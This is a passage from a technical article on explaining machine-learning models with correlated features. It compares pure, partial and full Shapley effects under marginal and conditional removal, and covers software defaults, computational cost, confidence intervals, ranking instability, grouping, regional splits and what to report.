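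Pure effects are better for detecting this kind of bias than conditional Shapley values, which Chen, Janizek and their co-authors suggest using. Conditional Shapley values shrink when we add other correlated columns, as in the earlier example with ten features, whereas pure effects stay the same. The same researchers note that simpler methods, such as correlation analysis, can also identify proxies.

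A large pure conditional effect shows that the model's outputs differ with the attribute, but not that the model uses it. The difference may or may not be unfair. A pure effect of zero doesn't rule out proxies, because their contributions can cancel, as they did for the unused x₃ in the earlier model x₁ + x₂.

If the model does include the attribute, its coefficient is hard to interpret without the pure effect. Haufe and colleagues describe a hiring model with a nonzero weight on a protected attribute. The model may be using the attribute to predict job performance, or it may be removing the attribute's influence from another input. In the second case, deleting the attribute could make the decisions depend more on the attribute.

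### Deciding which measurements to stop collecting

For this task we need to know how much we lose when one feature is missing and all the others remain. The full effect on variance or prediction error measures this, provided the removal rule matches how the system will handle the missing value. If the system estimates the missing x₁ from the other features, we lose 1.6% of the output's variance. If it fills in the mean instead, the average squared error is 4, or 11.9% of the variance.

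Shapley effects would mislead us here because they give x₄ 22% of the variance, although we lose nothing by dropping it as long as we keep the other features. Pure effects mislead in the opposite way about suppressors. In the model x₁ − x₂ for brain recordings, the second channel has no pure effect, but without it we lose half of the output's variance. Requiring association with the target would also point to the wrong channel.

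Full effects have a trap of their own, because we can't add them up to decide about several features. With the missing features estimated from those that remain, the losses are:

| No longer measured | Output variance lost |
|---|---|
| x₄ | 0% |
| x₁ | 1.6% |
| x₁ and x₄ | 1.8% |
| x₁ and x₂ | 4.6% |
| x₁, x₂ and x₃ | 13.2% |
| All four | 100% |

The separate losses for x₁, x₂ and x₃ add up to only 4.7%, about a third of the loss when we drop all three together. Each of the four features looks nearly worthless by its full effect, but dropping all four loses everything, so we have to evaluate the whole set that we plan to drop.

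The table also shows that x₄ alone lets us recover 86.8% of the variance, which could make it worth keeping if it is a cheap blood test and the other three features are expensive scans. We would need a new model or a way to estimate the missing inputs, because the present formula doesn't use x₄. The savings also depend on the correlations staying as they are. If the features became uncorrelated, for instance in a new group of patients, a system without x₁ would lose at least a third of the variance, while one missing only x₄ would still lose nothing.

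## Computing and reporting the effects

Few users deliberately choose a removal rule. Most use their software's default, which in shap, the most popular package, is usually marginal removal. In *RelShap*, Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2026) describe marginal removal as the default for Kernel SHAP, the package's general-purpose method.

The package calls marginal removal "interventional" and also has two model-specific alternatives. For tree models, the path-dependent option follows both branches of every split on an unknown feature and weights each branch by the share of training rows that went down it. For linear models, the correlation-dependent option uses conditional removal and computes the conditional means from the features' covariance matrix.

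Releases from 2025 had these settings. Names and defaults have changed before, so it is worth checking them against the installed version.

| Tool | Default | Setting that changes it |
|---|---|---|
| shap, tree models | Marginal if the user supplies background data, otherwise path-dependent | `feature_perturbation` |
| shap, linear models | Marginal | `feature_perturbation`, or the `Impute` masker in newer code |
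| shapr | None, the user has to pick a method | `approach` (most options are conditional, `"independence"` is marginal) |
| shapiq, tabular data | Marginal | `imputer` |

A small test can show whether any version of a general-purpose or linear explainer uses marginal or conditional removal. The test uses simulated data with two standard Gaussian features that have a correlation of 0.9, and the model is 2x₁. At (1, 1), the Shapley value of the unused feature is 0 under marginal removal and about 0.9 under conditional removal. The test can't distinguish the path-dependent option from marginal removal, because both give 0 to a feature that no tree splits on.

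### What each effect costs

Computing a pure or full effect requires two restricted predictions. Computing an exact partial effect can require one for every subset of the features, or 2^d predictions for d features.

| Features | All pure and full effects | All exact partial effects |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 16 |
| 10 | 22 | 1,024 |
| 30 | 62 | about 1.07 billion |

Each restricted prediction is an average over many model runs. With 512 background rows, the case in the last line of the table requires about 31,000 runs for the pure and full effects and 550 billion for the partial effects.

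Software therefore usually estimates Shapley values from a sample of sets or orders. One random order takes d + 1 restricted predictions and gives one change for every feature. The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of orders, but strong correlation makes it large because most of a feature's credit comes from the few orders in which it is first. In the earlier example with seven unused features and three used ones, each unused feature had a Shapley value of 0.58. Estimating that value from thirty random orders gives a standard error of about 0.29, while the values of used and unused features differ by only 0.07.

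Tree models are an exception because TreeSHAP can compute exact values for its own removal rule without going through every set of features. Sarpong and Commey give its running time as proportional to the product of the number of trees, the number of leaves and the square of the depth.

### Estimating the conditional distribution

For conditional removal, Aas and colleagues proposed several ways to estimate the distribution of the unknown features given the known ones:

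- **Gaussian.** Estimate the means and covariances, then use the formula for jointly normal variables.
- **Gaussian copula.** Convert each feature to a normal scale using its ranks, draw the unknown features on that scale, and convert them back. This allows skewed features but still assumes a Gaussian pattern of dependence.
- **Nearby samples.** Take the unknown features from real rows, giving more weight to rows whose known features are close to those of the explained instance.

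Some later researchers train a neural network to generate the unknown features, and others train a regression to predict the model's output directly from the known features. Vine copulas build the joint distribution from two-feature pieces, which allows more varied forms of dependence between features.

Lee and colleagues point out that any error in the estimated distribution directly affects the credit features receive. In the four-feature model at a correlation of 0.9, the pure effects at (1, 1, 1, 1) were 5.6 for x₁ and 5.4 for x₄. If we overestimated x₄'s correlation with each used feature as 0.94 and estimated everything else correctly, x₄ would get 5.64 and rank first.

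Sampling from nearby rows can cause the same mistake. Herbinger and colleagues estimate the effect of knowing one feature by sorting the rows into bins by that feature's value and taking the other features from rows in the same bin. With four equally full bins, the value 1 falls in the top quarter, where a standard normal variable averages 1.27, so using that bin overstates what a value of 1 implies about the other features. The estimated pure effect is 6.58 for x₁ and 6.86 for the unused x₄, so x₄ again ranks first. With 20 bins, the estimates are 5.37 and 5.05, which restores the right order, although both are still about 0.3 off.

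If the method draws replacement values and runs the model on them, the full effect of an unused feature such as x₄ is exactly zero, however bad the estimated distribution is, because replacing x₄ can't change the output. A regression that predicts the output from the known features can give x₄ a nonzero full effect, because it never runs the original model on the replacement values.

### Confidence intervals for conditional importance

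*Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) provides confidence intervals for a feature's importance over a whole data set. It defines importance as a Shapley value based on how closely the restricted predictions match the model's output. This value equals the Shapley effect from sensitivity analysis multiplied by the output's variance. According to the paper, neither shapr nor xplainfi, an R package for feature importance, provides intervals with established coverage for such importances.

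The method has three steps:

1. Split the data into three parts. Estimate the features' distribution from two parts and score the rows in the remaining one, then rotate.
2. For each row, sample 30 orders and measure how much the squared gap between the restricted prediction and the output shrinks when the feature becomes known.
3. Average the row scores. Their standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of rows is the standard error, and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way.

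The second step needs a correction because each restricted prediction is an average of 20 random draws, and the noise in that average inflates the squared gap. With only x₄ known in the four-feature model, the true average squared gap is 4.44, and the uncorrected estimate would be too high by 4.44 ÷ 20, or 0.22. The paper instead computes two separate averages of ten draws each and multiplies the two gaps. The errors in the two averages are independent, so the product is correct on average.

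In simulations with 500 rows and independent features, the 95% intervals contained the true value 91% to 96% of the time. For a pair of features with a correlation of 0.9, this coverage fell to 73% for one and 68% for the other. More data did not fix the problem, because the standard errors are too small even though the estimates still approach the true values. The paper recommends scoring correlated features as a group when their correlations reach about 0.9, or using a bootstrap, which estimates the uncertainty by repeating the calculation on resampled data.

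Assuming the wrong kind of distribution also reduces coverage. When the method assumed a Gaussian copula but the dependence in the data was strongest among low values, coverage for the two affected features was 80% and 88%.

Even with a perfect interval, a "significant" conditional importance means only that the feature carries information about the output, not that the model uses it. In another of the paper's simulations, the model is 2x₁ + x₃, and an unused x₂ has a correlation of 0.8 with x₁. The true conditional importance of x₂ is 1.28, and its interval excluded zero in all 60 simulated data sets. The interval for its marginal importance, whose true value is zero, excluded zero in 5% of them.

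### Uncertainty in the coefficients

These intervals take the model as given. But the model's coefficients are also estimates, and correlation makes them less certain. For ordinary least squares, the standard error of a coefficient is approximately

σ ÷ √(n × v),

where σ is the standard deviation of the random error in the target, n is the number of samples and v is the variance of the feature that remains once the other fitted features are known. At a correlation of 0.9, v is only 0.147 for a model with three terms, compared with 1 for uncorrelated features.

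| Standard error at ρ = 0.9 | 10,000 samples, error variance 0.01 | 100 samples, error variance 1 |
|---|---|---|
| One coefficient | 0.003 | 0.26 |
| Difference between two coefficients | 0.004 | 0.45 |
| Sum of all three coefficients | 0.001 | 0.10 |

The middle column uses the setting of the experiment by Fumagalli and colleagues. The coefficients there are accurate to about 0.003, yet the credit for x₄ ranges from 0 to 5.4 depending on the explanation. Uncertainty about the model can't explain this difference, and collecting more data would not reduce it.

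The last column describes a small, noisy study, where sampling error is a second problem. The true coefficients of x₁ and x₂ are both 2, but one sample might give 2.3 and 1.8 and the next the reverse, so any ranking of the two features reflects only noise. If we also fit x₄, the standard error of each coefficient rises slightly, to 0.28, and x₄ gets a small nonzero coefficient.

Switching to conditional removal doesn't stabilize the ranking. When all the features have the value 1, the pure conditional effects of x₁ and x₂ differ by (1 − ρ) times the difference between their coefficients. This factor shrinks both the gap and its error to a tenth of their size, so the order reverses in the same samples. The conditional partial and full effects also rank x₁ and x₂ in the same order as their coefficients at this input.

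### An impossibility result for rankings

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, turn this instability into a theorem. They consider a ranking of features and three properties it might have:

- It is faithful to a model if it puts feature j above feature k whenever the model's explanation gives j more credit.
- It is stable if it is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
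- It is complete if it puts one feature above the other in every pair.

They prove that no ranking has all three properties if the models satisfy what they call the Rashomon property. This property means that for any two features in a correlated group, one possible model gives more credit to the first and another gives more to the second.

The proof uses two such features, j and k, and two models that order them differently. A complete ranking has to put one feature above the other, say j above k, and a stable ranking keeps that order for both models. But one of the models gives k more credit than j, so the ranking isn't faithful to that model.

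Caraker and colleagues also proved the theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step, so it is certain that the theorem follows from its assumptions. The proof does not use correlation. It relies on the Rashomon property, which the theorem assumes. If two models rank a pair of features differently, no fixed order can match both.

The practical question is when training produces such models. The paper argues from symmetry that if two features play interchangeable roles in the data and the training procedure treats them alike, each should rank higher half the time. This fits x₁ and x₂, which have equal coefficients. The paper extends the conclusion to any two features in a correlated group, but correlation alone doesn't imply equal chances. With 100 samples and unit noise, the coefficients of x₁ and x₄ differ by 2, and the estimated difference has a standard error of 0.45.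 The fitted order would be wrong in fewer than one sample in 10,000, despite the correlation of 0.9.

The paper's experiments don't make clear how far apart two coefficients must be for separately trained models to rank them consistently. For a correlation of 0.9 and coefficients that differ by 0.2, two separately trained models order the pair differently 48% of the time in one table and 0% in another. The paper also extends the theorem to conditional Shapley values when two features have equal causal effects and symmetric causal positions. Its experiment doesn't test this extension because it used shap's interventional option, which is marginal removal.

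Instability is common in practice, though. Caraker and colleagues found it in 68% of 77 public data sets.

The theorem leaves two useful options. We can rank the features of one model and accept that a retrained model may give a different order, or we can look for a ranking that holds across models and report ties where the models disagree. For the second option, Caraker and colleagues train many models with different random seeds and average their feature credits, a method they call DASH. In simulated data with a correlation of 0.9, averaging 25 models reduced the share of reversed pairs from 18.7% to 3.7%.

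Ranking two features with a 5% chance of getting the order wrong takes about 2.71 × (s ÷ Δ)² models, where Δ is the average difference in their credit and s is the standard deviation of that difference between models. One pair of measurements in a breast cancer data set needed about 120 models. If two features have the same average credit, Δ is zero and no number of models is enough to rank them, so the report should show a tie.

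An averaged ranking describes what the training procedure tends to produce, but it may not describe the particular model that rejected someone's loan application. To explain a decision like that, Caraker and colleagues recommend reporting that model's credits with a warning that their order is unstable.

### Scoring correlated features as a group

Grouping features addresses both problems. A group's pure effect is the change when all its features become known together before any others, and its full effect is the change when this happens after all the others are known.

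If we put all four features of the linear model into one group, the group gets 6 under every removal rule (with a baseline at the means) and for all three effects. With 100 samples and unit noise, the sum of the coefficients also has a smaller standard error (0.10) than any single coefficient (0.26 or more). A sample can easily overestimate x₁'s coefficient and underestimate x₂'s, but these errors largely cancel in the sum.

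The group has to include every strongly correlated feature, even those the model doesn't use. Suppose we group x₁, x₂ and x₃ because the model uses them, and leave x₄ on its own. Under conditional removal, x₄ adds 5.4 if it comes first and 0 if it comes last. With only two players, its Shapley value is the average, 2.7. That is almost twice the 1.406 it gets when all four features are separate, so a poorly chosen group can make the problem worse.

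Sometimes one column completely determines another. Lee and colleagues describe a loan approval model whose inputs include age and life stage. Each age belongs to exactly one stage. For a 35-year-old applicant, Kernel SHAP ranked life stage first, with a credit of 0.23, but some of the hybrid inputs used to compute that credit combine an age of 35 with the stage "older". Their method, RelShap, allows only combinations that obey the rules of the original database. With RelShap, life stage gets zero credit and age ranks first.

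Lee and colleagues call the original ranking an artifact. This is too strong if the model uses the life-stage column, because marginal removal then describes the function correctly, though partly for inputs that can't occur. Scoring age and life stage as a group avoids this dispute, because the two columns are always replaced together from the same row and so never contradict each other.

The drawback of grouping is that we can't tell from a group's credit which of its features the model uses or which ones we could stop measuring.

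### Splitting the data into regions

GRANITE, the method of Herbinger and colleagues, keeps the features separate and divides the data instead. It searches for regions where two chosen explanations, such as a marginal and a conditional one, nearly agree. It then computes each region's averages using only the rows in that region.

The procedure resembles growing a decision tree:

1. Start with all the data as one region. For every row and feature, calculate the difference between the two explanations. Square the differences, add them up over the features and average over the rows. This is the region's disagreement.
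2. For each feature, try up to 39 cut points. Recalculate both explanations on each side of every cut, and keep the cut with the lowest total disagreement.
3. Repeat within each new region until the tree reaches its maximum depth, a region has fewer than 40 rows or its disagreement falls below a small threshold.
4. Work back up the tree and undo any split that reduces the disagreement too little to justify the extra regions.

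GRANITE normally compares pure and full effects because they need few restricted predictions. It also reduces computation by using each hybrid input twice. An input with x₁ from row A and everything else from row B helps to show the effect of adding x₁ first for row A and of adding it last for row B. Even so, 1,000 rows and ten features require about ten million model runs.

Herbinger and colleagues illustrate the idea with the earlier model 3x₁x₂ + x₃ + 2x₄, in which x₃ is −1 or 1 and x₄ equals x₃ plus independent noise. The full conditional effect of x₄ is again 2(x₄ − x₃), because x₄ is the only unknown once the other features are given, and its average is then x₃.

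At x₃ = 1 and x₄ = 2, the full conditional effect is 2, the pure conditional effect is about 4.96, and both marginal effects are 4. If we split the data by x₃ and compute the effects only in the region where x₃ = 1, x₄ averages 1 and is independent of the other features. All four effects then equal 2(x₄ − 1), which is 2 at x₄ = 2.

The explanations agree, but they start from this region's average output of 3 instead of the whole data set's average of 0. This baseline already includes part of what x₃ and x₄ contribute, and x₃ gets no credit because it never varies within the region. A regional explanation therefore needs to state how the regions were defined and give each region's average output.

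The main test used hourly bicycle rentals in 2011 and 2012, with ten features describing the time and weather. Herbinger and colleagues trained three types of model and measured how much disagreement remained on test data after one, two and three levels of splits. The ranges cover the three models' averages.

| Explanations compared | One level | Two levels | Three levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| M plot and partial dependence | 36–37% | 15–18% | 11–16% |
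| Conditional and permutation importance | 21–26% | 6–10% | 2–5% |
| ICE curves and partial dependence | 26–30% | 10–12% | 3–4% |
| Permutation importance and pure importance | 36–42% | 12–16% | 3–6% |

The removal rule causes the disagreement in the top two rows, and interactions cause it in the bottom two. Three levels of splits produce at most eight regions, so the remaining explanations are few enough to read.

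Over the whole data set, permutation importance ranked the working-day column second, while conditional importance gave it nothing because the day of the week and the holiday column determine it. After the splits, both gave it no importance in any region. But GRANITE had used that column to define the regions, and the model behaves very differently on working days. Someone who saw only the regional importances could wrongly conclude that the column doesn't matter.

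GRANITE works best when the dependence changes abruptly, as it does with x₃ in the toy model. Smooth correlations are harder to remove. If we split the four-feature data at x₁ = 0, the correlation between x₁ and each other feature falls only from 0.9 to 0.78 within each half. Removing the correlation would take many more splits, which would leave fewer rows in each region.

### What to report

Sarpong and Commey argue that no method of attributing credit is free of assumptions. They organize methods by five choices, including how a method defines a missing feature and what it compares the prediction with, and they propose a checklist of ten things to report:

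- **The question:** the model and the output being explained; what counts as a feature and how features are grouped; the baseline or background data.
- **The method:** the removal rule; how the method samples sets or orders; which mathematical conditions it satisfies; the approximation error, including random seeds.
- **The evidence:** whether the explanation changes when the model's weights are randomized; measures of accuracy and stability; known weaknesses in this setting.

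Their example shows how short such a report can be. It covers a credit-risk model with 14 features, explained with marginal Shapley values and 1,000 background rows. In one entry, they describe the calculation as exact, with no sampling error. That is true only for those 1,000 rows, since another sample would give slightly different averages.

When features are correlated, a report should include three things beyond the checklist. It should state whether each score is a pure, partial or full effect, which the checklist doesn't explicitly require. That distinction made the difference between 5.4 and 0 for x₄ under the same removal rule. The checklist's suggested stability measures mostly concern small changes to the input, so the report should also show how much refitting the model changes the credits. If the method uses conditional removal, readers also need to know how it estimated the conditional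 distribution and how strongly the features are correlated.

For x₄, a sufficient report might read: "In the prediction for (1, 1, 1, 1), x₄ has a pure effect of 5.4 under conditional removal, relative to an average output of 0. We used the true Gaussian distribution, in which every pair of features has a correlation of 0.9. The model does not use x₄, whose full effect is 0. The fitted coefficients have standard errors of about 0.003."
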